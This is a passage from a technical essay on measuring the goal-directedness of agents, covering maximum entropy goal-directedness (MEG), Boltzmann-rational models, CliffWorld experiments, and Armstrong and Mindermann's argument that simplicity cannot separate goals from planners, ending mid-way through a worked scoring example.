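The log odds in *Agents and Devices* depend on a prior over goals and on the family of goal-free models used for comparison, and changing either can reverse the conclusion. Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt use neither in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They keep the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, set its rationality parameter β to the value that best predicts the system, and measure how much better than chance its predictions are. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It uses only the best-fitting goal and noise level, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over goals and noise levels in *Agents and Devices*.

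### Why one parameter is enough

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because agents can pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility u that some policy could attain. For each u they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that earns u on average. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a more formal justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts, the maximum entropy choice minimises the expected log loss.

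For a single decision, the result takes one line of calculus. The modeller maximises the entropy −Σ π(a) ln π(a), subject to Σ π(a) U(a) = u and to the probabilities summing to one. With a Lagrange multiplier β for the first constraint and μ for the other, setting the derivative to zero gives

−ln π(a) − 1 + β U(a) + μ = 0,

so π(a) is proportional to exp(β U(a)). This is the Boltzmann rule, and β is the only number left to choose. Each value of u fixes it, and it is negative when u is worse than random choice would earn.

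In an MDP with a fixed number of steps, the entropy of later decisions counts too. The same derivation then leads to

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), Q(s, a) = U(s) + E[V(s′)],

where the sum runs over actions and the recursion works backwards from the last step. The policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). MacDermott and colleagues call it soft-optimal, and they prove that each attainable expected utility has exactly one such policy.

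These Q-values differ slightly from those of Ramachandran and Amir, who assume that the agent acts optimally after the current step. A soft-optimal agent allows for its own later mistakes. Suppose one move leads to a state where all four actions are worth 1, and another leads to a state where one action is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0. Ramachandran and Amir's rule makes the two moves equally likely, since the best action is worth 1 in both states. At β = 1, the soft-optimal agent prefers the first move by odds of 1.9 to 1, because a mistake there does no harm.

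The entropy here is causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it has seen so far. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also reward randomness in the environment, and so favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The Boltzmann rule can also be justified without starting from entropy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives both the rule and the soft values from axioms. The central axiom is that the relative preference between two actions doesn't depend on which other actions are available. The ε-greedy rule violates this axiom. With two actions and a small ε, the better one is much more likely than the other, but adding a third action that is better than both makes the original two equally likely. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

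Pitis warns that the axiom is unsuitable when actions are near-duplicates. Pitis also intends the axioms as advice on how an agent should choose, so they give weaker support to a model of how an unknown system does choose.

### The score and the mouse

For a known utility function U, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/|A|))],

where the sum runs over the decisions, the expectation is over the behaviour that π produces, and |A| is the number of actions. The second term is the log probability under random choice. Setting β to 0 makes the two terms equal, so the score is never negative. Its maximum is ln |A| per decision, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one.

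MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The Boltzmann rule gives a move towards the cheese a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

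0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

against ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference is 0.19 nats, and that is the mouse's MEG. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, an infinite β predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

### Fitting β by matching expected utility

In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues find β by gradient ascent. The derivative of the predictive gain with respect to β is

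E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U],

the expected utility of the actual system minus that of the model. For a single decision, this follows from ln π_β(a) = β U(a) − ln Σ exp(β U(b)), since the derivative of the last term is the model's expected utility.

The algorithm starts from some β, computes the soft Q-values, and calculates what the model's policy would earn. It raises β if the system earns more than the model and lowers β if the system earns less. The gain is a concave function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. For the 80% mouse, which earns 0.6 on average, suppose β starts at 0 and the step size is 1. The model earns 0, so β rises to 0.6. The model then earns 0.54, so β rises to 0.66, then to 0.68, and converges to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For a perfect mouse, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

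The algorithm and the score both depend on the system only through its expected utility. On average, the log probabilities of the actions add up to β times the system's expected utility minus a quantity that depends only on β and the environment. Two policies with the same expected utility therefore have the same known-utility MEG. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, also succeeds on 80% of trials. It therefore also scores 0.19, although half of its behaviour is perfectly predictable. A mouse that always goes left succeeds half the time and scores zero, which seems right if the goal is cheese.

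This supports a criticism from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They list MEG among the measures that equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore capability, even though Tom Everitt worked on both papers. An agent that tries hard and lacks the skill would score low. Their own measure is a ratio:

(actual return − random return) / (return at full use of the agent's capabilities − random return).

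They estimate the capabilities from subtasks. For example, they ask a language model to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, then simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured as carefully during the whole task as it did in the subtask. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below the full score of 1, often because the models took too few measurements. A clumsy agent that does its best would score 1. This ratio requires a task that splits into testable parts, while MEG can be used without such a split.

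### Why β has to be refitted

It would be simpler to put the utility function into the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1, as researchers often do in IRL with neural networks. The trouble is that utilities have no natural unit. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the original utility and −0.018 with every utility doubled, so the same mouse would appear more goal-directed towards "twice the cheese". (The paper prints these two figures beside its discussion of the 80% mouse, but they fit the perfect one.)

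For the 80% mouse, the error is in the opposite direction. Its average log probability falls from −0.53 to −0.82 when the utilities double, which is worse than the coin toss. The doubled utilities make the model's predictions too confident, so the mouse's mistakes lower the average sharply. Refitting halves β, which cancels the doubling, so MEG stays at 0.19.

Multiplying the utilities by a negative number also leaves MEG unchanged, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 too, with β = −ln 2. The ε-greedy agents of Orseau and colleagues had a similar symmetry as a side effect of a uniform prior on ε, but MacDermott and colleagues defend the symmetry. They interpret MEG as a measure of how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on U is an accident, and very bad performance is as unlikely to happen by accident as very good performance.

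They also note that anyone who disagrees can simply make the score negative when the policy does worse than random. This fix matters most when the observer is asking about one particular goal, for example whether a system is trying to help or to harm. If the observer searches over all utility functions on some outcome, the search includes both U and −U, so avoiding cheese counts as pursuing its absence.

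### Unknown goals and the cliff

Often the system's goal is unknown. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues define MEG as the highest score that any utility function in a given class achieves. If a neural network represents the class, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights and β together. The gradient for the weights is again a difference between two expectations, one under the actual behaviour and one under the model. The score may have many local peaks as the weights vary, though not as β varies, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

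The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent up an extra square with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Known-utility MEG uses this reward, while unknown-utility MEG uses a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each state.

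One experiment makes the optimal policy worse by mixing in random moves at a rate ε. The scores are in nats, and those for unknown utility are means over several runs.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

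Both scores fall towards zero as the policy approaches random choice, as they should. But the optimal policy has a known-utility MEG of 37.8, and a small rate of random moves removes almost all of it. That seems too large a drop for a policy that still picks the best move about nine times in ten.

The dependence on expected utility may explain this. The ε-greedy policy follows a route that does not account for its own slips, and a slip near the cliff can lose 10 points. A soft-optimal policy does account for slips, so it can stay further from the cliff and get the same total while moving much more randomly. The soft-optimal model that matches the system's total therefore predicts its moves badly. The network can learn some other utility that fits the route, and it recovers 26.1 nats from the same behaviour.

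In the other experiment the policy is always optimal, but the goal region grows from one square to k squares along the top row and the back column.

| Goal squares (k) | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Known-utility MEG drops by half as the goal gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end. More policies do well on an easier goal, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. If only one of four moves is optimal, the model predicts an optimal agent's move better than chance by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If two are optimal, the model splits its prediction between them and the gain is 0.69 nats.

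Unknown-utility MEG stays near its starting level because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, even when others would do. A utility that rewards only those squares explains the behaviour just as well and is harder to satisfy by chance, so it gets a higher score. The best-scoring goal can therefore be narrower than the goal the policy was trained on. At k = 1 the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, although a good enough search would at least have found the true reward. The network's search evidently missed it, so the score it reached is only a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG.

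Searching for the best fit also inflates the score when data are scarce. An observer who has recorded runs but doesn't know the true policy can estimate MEG by averaging over those runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but that holds only if β is fixed, not if the observer fits it to the same runs. For example, a coin-tossing mouse has a MEG of zero. In two trials, it has a 50% chance of finding the cheese twice or missing it twice, and either result gives an estimate of 0.69 nats per trial. Otherwise the estimate is zero, so the average is 0.35. The bias shrinks as the observer records more trials and grows as they try more utility functions.

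### Which variables the goal may mention

Even with unlimited data, maximising over utility functions would be useless if any function were allowed. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows how to make any deterministic policy the unique optimum, by assigning a reward of 0 to the action the policy takes and −1 to every other action. Every such policy would then have the maximum MEG.

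MEG has no prior to penalise this reward. Instead, the observer chooses target variables, and the utility function may depend only on those. In an MDP, the targets can be the states, which leaves out the agent's own actions. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

The restriction greatly lowers the predictive gain for behaviour that is regular but aimless. A robot that circles clockwise around the eight outer cells of the nine-cell board has a gain of 1.39 nats per step, the maximum, when the reward can depend on actions. When utility depends only on the cell, the gain is at most about 0.16 nats per step over a long run. This is because a robot that wanders back and forth along the edge can visit the same cells equally often, and so earn the same utility while moving far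 more randomly. The remaining 0.16 arises because the circling robot never enters the centre.

If the robot is a guard with orders to patrol clockwise, however, the low score is wrong, because the goal concerns how the robot moves. Letting the reward depend on actions again would cover this patrol, but not every goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, meaning one that ignores earlier history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example "always go in the same direction". If a Markov reward makes going north everywhere and going east everywhere both optimal, it also makes any mixture of the two optimal, even though a mixture changes direction.

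Widening the target to whole histories would cover such goals, but it can also bring back the overfitting. On a board without wind, the sequence of cells usually determines the sequence of moves. Rewarding one exact sequence of cells then has the same effect as rewarding actions, so excluding actions from the targets does not always prevent overfitting.

A system may also pursue something that the observer didn't think to measure, in which case its MEG will be misleadingly low. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a small example, in which a language model had to cross a grid that contained a useless key. 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. A score based on reaching the stated goal treats those moves as noise, and only a utility that can depend on the key's position would detect the attraction.

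One theorem makes it easier to choose targets. If a set of variables S carries all of the agent's influence on a later outcome T, then MEG towards S is at least as high as MEG towards T. The proof defines a utility function on S by giving each value of S the expected utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions. An agent with plans for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, provided the observer measures all the relevant parts of that state. This means that MEG towards tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the agent wants that state for its own sake.

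Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these choices prevent any objective measurement. Some of their cases are easy to answer. They say that random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour in a maze without cheese, or in one where every path ends in a black hole. All policies earn the same in such a maze, so the only maximum entropy policy is the uniform one, and the definition gives every mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all mice are equally goal-directed. It is more natural to read the zero as an absence of evidence, since MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides.

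Rajcic and Søgaard's question about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description implies different target variables and possibly a different score. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who accepts Dennett's view could agree and still find the measure useful.

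MacDermott and colleagues hope to avoid choosing external variables by letting the utility depend on a neural network's hidden states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does something similar. It fits a one-step Boltzmann model to a language model's moves, with the value of each state a linear function of the model's activations, but it aims to estimate those values, not to compute MEG. Hidden states may also encode the action the network is about to take. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that reasoning shifts a model's representations towards its next action, so a utility over hidden states would need some other protection against copying the policy.

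### Restriction or penalty

MacDermott and colleagues suggest an alternative in a footnote: penalising more complex utility functions. Xu and Rivera also mention a simplicity prior as an alternative to their sparse rewards. A penalty needs no list of permitted variables, so the guard's orders to patrol clockwise could count as a goal, with only a modest penalty because they are short to describe. A penalty would also distinguish between simple and complex utilities over the same variables, which the restriction does not. Once the observer has chosen states as the target, the restriction allows a utility with a different arbitrary value on each of CliffWorld's 40 squares as readily as one that rewards a single square.

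However, a complexity penalty requires a description language and a rule for how much predictive gain offsets each bit of description. Bayesian comparison fixes the rule because the prior and the likelihood are both probabilities, so each bit lowers the log posterior by ln 2 nats. MEG is an expected gain per run, so whether the gain exceeds the penalty depends on how many runs one counts. Picking out one square of 40 takes about 5.3 bits, or 3.7 nats, which is small beside a score of 37.8. A reward that copies an arbitrary deterministic policy, with one of four moves for each square, takes 80 bits, or 55 nats. That is more than the gain from one run with a score of 37.8, but less than the gain from two.

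Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare goal-based explanations with devices that can also be fitted to the behaviour. A device that copies the policy is about as complex as a reward that copies it, so the copying reward gains no advantage however long the record is. MEG compares against random choice, whose predictions don't improve with more data. A fixed penalty would therefore stop mattering as the runs accumulate, and MEG would still need the limit on target variables to exclude rewards that copy the policy.

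## The objection that simplicity cannot separate goals from planning

A reward that copies the policy is also central to the main objection against inferring goals with a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how an observer could learn what people want when they don't act rationally. Bayesian IRL assumes a rule that turns goals into actions, usually the Boltzmann rule, but Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer infer the rule as well. They conclude that the observer can't determine from behaviour and simplicity alone which part of a policy is the goal and which part is the way of pursuing it. Their paper is about human preferences and doesn't discuss goal-directedness, but its constructions apply to any score based on description length.

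### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward and a planner. The reward R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, which is deterministic.

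Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy π under some planner, because there is a planner that returns π for every reward. The robot that goes straight to the top right corner of the nine-cell board might therefore have the goal of reaching the bottom left, with a planner that sends it to the top right whatever its goal.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. A policy's regret is the highest total reward that any policy could earn minus the total it earns. Suppose a helper takes over the robot in its starting corner, knowing only that each step in the top right corner is worth either +1 or −1. The best possible total is 6.561 if the value is +1 and 0 if it is −1. If the helper's policy spends a discounted total of x steps in that corner, its regret is 6.561 − x in the first case and x in the second. Whatever x is, one of these is at least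 3.28, half of the worst possible regret.

The same argument works for every reward, because the regrets for R and −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst totals for R. Applying it to the reward with the widest gap shows that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the maximum.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and others. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little new in this part and thought the simplicity argument was the important contribution.

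### Three degenerate pairs

This result holds even under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, although such priors usually weaken results of this kind. The prior does not heavily penalise a planner that ignores its reward, even though such a planner looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with three planner-reward pairs built from the policy itself.

| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
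| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Copying | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others |
| Reversed | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for the others |

The indifferent, copying and reversed pairs of planner and reward all produce exactly the policy π. A pair's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair, and call its length K. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for π. From there, a further instruction gives the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, or the copying reward, which is 1 for doing what π does. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward in the original pair gives the reversed pair. The complexity of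 each of the three pairs therefore exceeds K by at most a few short instructions.

If these instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most K + c bits long. No compatible pair is shorter than K, so all three are within c bits of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if c is small. They point out that picking the highest reward needs only a loop, a comparison and some storage.

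The argument does depend on the language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair for a given person is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long, but they would already need to know the correct pair.

Negating both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged for any planner-reward pair, including non-degenerate ones. If a planner p pursues R, then a planner that negates its input reward and then applies p produces the same behaviour from −R. The negation adds only a few bits, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

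### Is the reasonable pair any longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair people consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate pairs, though they call this a conjecture. If it were just as short, the degenerate pairs would be less of a problem.

Their main argument is that human biases are detailed, and a reasonable pair has to specify that detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the indifferent pair, no action counts as a mistake, because every policy has zero regret when the reward is zero. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so choosing one set of judgements takes extra information. Philosophers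 and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate pairs, as the conjecture requires. The policy is complex too, and the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate it. If a brain passes goals to a planner, a program that does the same could be shorter than any alternative, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to contain that program. The reasonable pair includes facts missing from the policy, such as which habits are mistakes, but this doesn't show that it is more complex. For example, a program that prints a million digits of √2 contains a method for finding roots, which isn't in the digits, but the program is far shorter than they are.

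The NeurIPS reviewer also asked for better support for the assumption that biases remain complex once the policy is known, and found the reply convincing. Still, the evidence for this assumption is mostly that nobody has found a simple rule, which is a weaker result than the theorem about degenerate pairs.

### What the pairs do to a score of goal-directedness

The dispute about the reasonable pair doesn't affect the score. The indifferent pair describes the system without a goal, and the copying pair describes it as pursuing one. Their lengths differ by at most c bits for any policy, whether it belongs to a chess champion or a robot with an arbitrary reaction in each cell. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest of all, the indifferent planner can contain it, so the goal-based description is at most c bits shorter than the goal-free one.

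A small artificial code shows how this works on the nine-cell board. It uses 2 bits to specify one of four planners: indifferent, greedy, reward-minimising, or optimal. The optimal planner looks ahead and breaks ties in favour of east. Its only input is the number of a single rewarded cell, which takes 4 bits. Each of the other planners takes as input a table with one of four moves for each cell, which takes 18 bits.

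Suppose a robot moves exactly as the optimal planner would if the goal were the top right corner. Its shortest goal-based description takes 6 bits and its shortest goal-free description takes 20. This 14-bit difference favours a goal by 9.7 nats. For a robot with a randomly chosen move in each cell, the indifferent, copying and reversed pairs all take 20 bits. The two pairs with a goal together get two thirds of the posterior, even though the robot has no goal in any ordinary sense.

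Suppose the code had one more feature that, for 3 extra bits, let the indifferent planner contain any other pair in place of a table. The goal-free description of the first robot would fall from 20 bits to 9, and the lead of the goal-based description would fall from 9.7 nats to 2.1, even though the robot's behaviour would be the same. On a board of 10,000 cells, the table would take 20,000 bits, but the new feature would still take 3 bits.

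Simplicity can therefore separate agents from non-agents when the goal-free descriptions are limited, as in the first version of the code. Once a goal-free description may contain a planner, the log odds between the shortest descriptions stay between −c ln 2 and +c ln 2. The upper limit comes from the interpreter bound of Orseau and colleagues, and the lower limit comes from the copying reward. The range can still be large, since 20 bits allow odds of a million to one, but a score near either end mostly reflects how many bits the chosen language needs for "ignore the input" or "give reward 1 for doing this".

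More observation doesn't widen the range. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this by comparing general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can change the relative probability of the two theories, but physicists can ignore the angels because both theories make the same predictions. Preferences are different because an AI that maximised the wrong ones could do great harm. A score of goal-directedness has the same difficulty in a milder form, because someone who only wants predictions can use either description, but the score depends on which one is better.

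### The sign matters less

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want the money, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If Alice calls, she may want to win and think Bob is bluffing, or she may want to lose and think he has the better cards.

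This ambiguity is disastrous for someone trying to help Alice, but it hardly matters for deciding whether she is pursuing a goal, because she is pursuing one on either reading. Adding a reversed copy of every goal-based description at the same length gives the goal side one extra bit, or 0.69 nats. An unsigned score such as MEG treats pursuit and avoidance alike by design. The regret bound also doesn't directly apply to such a score, because using the score doesn't require acting on the inferred reward.

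### Fixing the planner

The most common reply is to fix the planner in advance, as Bayesian IRL already does. Under the Boltzmann rule with a positive β, a reward of zero produces uniformly random moves, so the indifferent pair can't explain orderly behaviour. The rule also excludes the reversed pair, because it always makes better actions more probable.

The copying pair still exists in a softer form. Setting every state's value to zero in the identifiability theorem of Cao and colleagues gives each action the reward λ ln π(a | s), which is λ times the logarithm of the action's probability. The agent then has no reason to look ahead, because no state is better than another. For a robot that bumps into the north wall on 60% of its moves and spreads the rest evenly, with λ = 1, the reward is −0.51 for bumping and −2.01 for each other move.

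If the planner is fixed, a simplicity prior on rewards lets the observer prefer simple goals to rewards that merely copy the policy. Only the length of the reward then varies, and "be in the top right corner" is much shorter than a list of log probabilities for each cell. But fixing the planner also removes every goal-free description except random choice. A score needs some of these descriptions for comparison, and if it admits all programs, it also admits goal-free descriptions with planners hidden inside them.

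The fixed rule may also be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noisily rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish later. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. Others found that in settings with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

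Even if the Boltzmann formula predicts an agent's actions accurately, it doesn't settle how to divide the agent into a planner and a reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a method that economists use to infer preferences. In the economists' model, each action has a random extra payoff that only the agent sees, and the agent always picks the best action. If these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the agent's choices follow Boltzmann probabilities with β = 1/σ from the observer's point of view. The same low β can therefore describe a careless planner with a steady goal or a perfect planner whose tastes keep shifting.

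### Allowing rewards on states only

Another reply is to exclude rewards that depend on actions, much as MEG restricts its target variables. This rules out the copying reward in the form that Armstrong and Mindermann give, because that form rewards particular actions. The indifferent pair remains, since its reward is always zero. This asymmetry is useful for a score because every policy then has a goal-free description, but only some have a description in terms of goals.

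But the restriction fails if the planner is unrestricted. For example, the reward of each cell could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the planner could map these numbers to north, east, south and west. This planner is a very short program, and it lets a reward on cells alone encode any deterministic policy. The observer therefore has to restrict the rewards and also require the planner to treat them as something to maximise.

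With both restrictions in place, some policies fit no reward. Cao and colleagues similarly note that if rewards cannot change over time, an arbitrary policy need not be consistent with any of them. As with MEG, the restriction can stop ruling out policies if a state may include the whole history, which Armstrong and Mindermann allow.

### Counting computation time

The copying pair is short, but it repeats computation. To pick a move on the nine-cell board, the greedy planner computes the reward of each of the four actions, running π each time. A measure that counts running time as well as length might therefore penalise the pair.

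Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length and one that adds the running time itself. Neither affects the indifferent pair, since a planner that does not use its reward runs about as fast as the policy. For the copying pair, running π four times adds only 2 bits under the logarithmic measure, but could add far more when the running time itself is added.

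They remove even this penalty by giving the planner the reward's source code. The planner checks whether the code has the form "run π and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs π once and returns π's action. Otherwise, it searches for the best action as before. This shortcut doesn't change the planner's output, but it makes the copying pair nearly as fast as the policy.

This casts doubt on the speed prior as a way around the interpreter bound. The prior removes the bound only because Orseau and colleagues don't count the agent model's planning time. If the observer counts planning time for both models, a planner takes about the same time whether it runs on its own or inside an indifferent planner, and the bound returns. An observer might defend leaving out planning time, for example because people find it easy to reason about goals, but this is an assumption about the observer and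 doesn't come from the behaviour.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the copying and reversed pairs have very simple planners. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and reward should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could still balance the two complexities by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the copying pair in the other.

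### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose accepting some assumptions openly. People routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share beliefs that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, because they specify which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle the rest.

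Shah and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter by training a neural network to act as the planner while also inferring the rewards. They simulated optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and other demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven rewarded squares. They assumed a demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids. In one version they also assumed the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent.

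They then planned with each inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward this earned. With the initial training, learning the planner and rewards together earned 86.4% of the maximum on average, against 79.7% for a network trained to be Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% for one trained to be optimal. Without the initial training, joint learning earned only 2.6%, but it predicted behaviour better when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. In that test it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with initial training.

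The planner and reward that predicted best together thus included a nearly worthless reward. The figure was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which would make sense if the planner accounted for most of the behaviour and the reward was close to arbitrary. Good predictions from a jointly learned planner and reward are therefore weak evidence of a goal, unless something keeps the planner close to rational.

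Known rewards can replace an assumption of near-rationality. When Shah and colleagues let the network learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, it earned 89.5%. Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. They prove that with enough data this method approaches the best possible inference, if the training examples and the new behaviour come from the same distribution. Their network came close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark.

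Work from 2026 extends the problem to other kinds of imperfect choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed and studies one who is still learning. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models choices between two options using rewards, attention and defaults. The log odds of choosing i over j are

β_ij (v_i − v_j) + η_ij,

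where v is the reward, β_ij is the attention paid to it and η_ij is a default tendency to pick i.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.39. They may value tea more by 1 unit, with attention of 1.39 and no default. They may value coffee more by 1 unit, with attention of 1 and a default of 2.39 towards tea. Or their attention may be zero and the default 1.39, in which case the reward has no influence, just as with the indifferent planner. The paper proves that any rewards and attention levels can fit the choices if the defaults are suitable, so more choices of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. If defaults are zero and attention can't be negative, the person must value tea more, but how much more is unknown.

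A goal-directedness score needs a further assumption about which descriptions count as goal-free. Training on systems with known rewards doesn't provide it, because a method trained only on systems with goals will attribute a goal to every system. The training set would also need systems that people agree have no goals. Xu and Rivera used random policies as their goal-free examples, but their taxi test suggests that these were not enough.

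## One record of behaviour scored in several ways

Scoring a system's goal-directedness requires assumptions about how noisy the system is, which goals are likely and what counts as behaviour without a goal. Working through a short record by hand shows how much each assumption matters.

A system chooses ten times among four outcomes, A, B, C and D. It picks A eight times and B twice. Each choice produces its outcome at once and has no effect on later choices, so there is nothing to plan. The observer considers four goals, one for each outcome. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for its outcome and 0 for the other three, and each has a prior probability of 1/4. The order of the choices doesn't matter, because under each model below, all sequences of eight As and two Bs are equally probable.

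### The goal-free model

The goal-free model is the device model of Orseau and colleagues with a single context. All possible sets of four frequencies are equally likely beforehand, and an outcome that has come up k times in n choices has probability (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. If the eight As come first, the evidence is

(1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 8/11) × (1/12 × 2/13) = 3! 8! 2!/13! = 1/12,870,

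or 7.77 × 10⁻⁵. Uniformly random choice gives the same record a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 81 times smaller.

### Boltzmann noise at three values of β

Under goal A, the Boltzmann rule gives A a probability of e^β/(e^β + 3) and each other outcome a probability of 1/(e^β + 3). The whole record then has probability e^(8β)/(e^β + 3)¹⁰. For goal B the numerator is e^(2β), and for goals C and D it is 1. Averaging over the four goals gives the evidence for an agent:

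M_g = ¼ (e^(8β) + e^(2β) + 2)/(e^β + 3)¹⁰.

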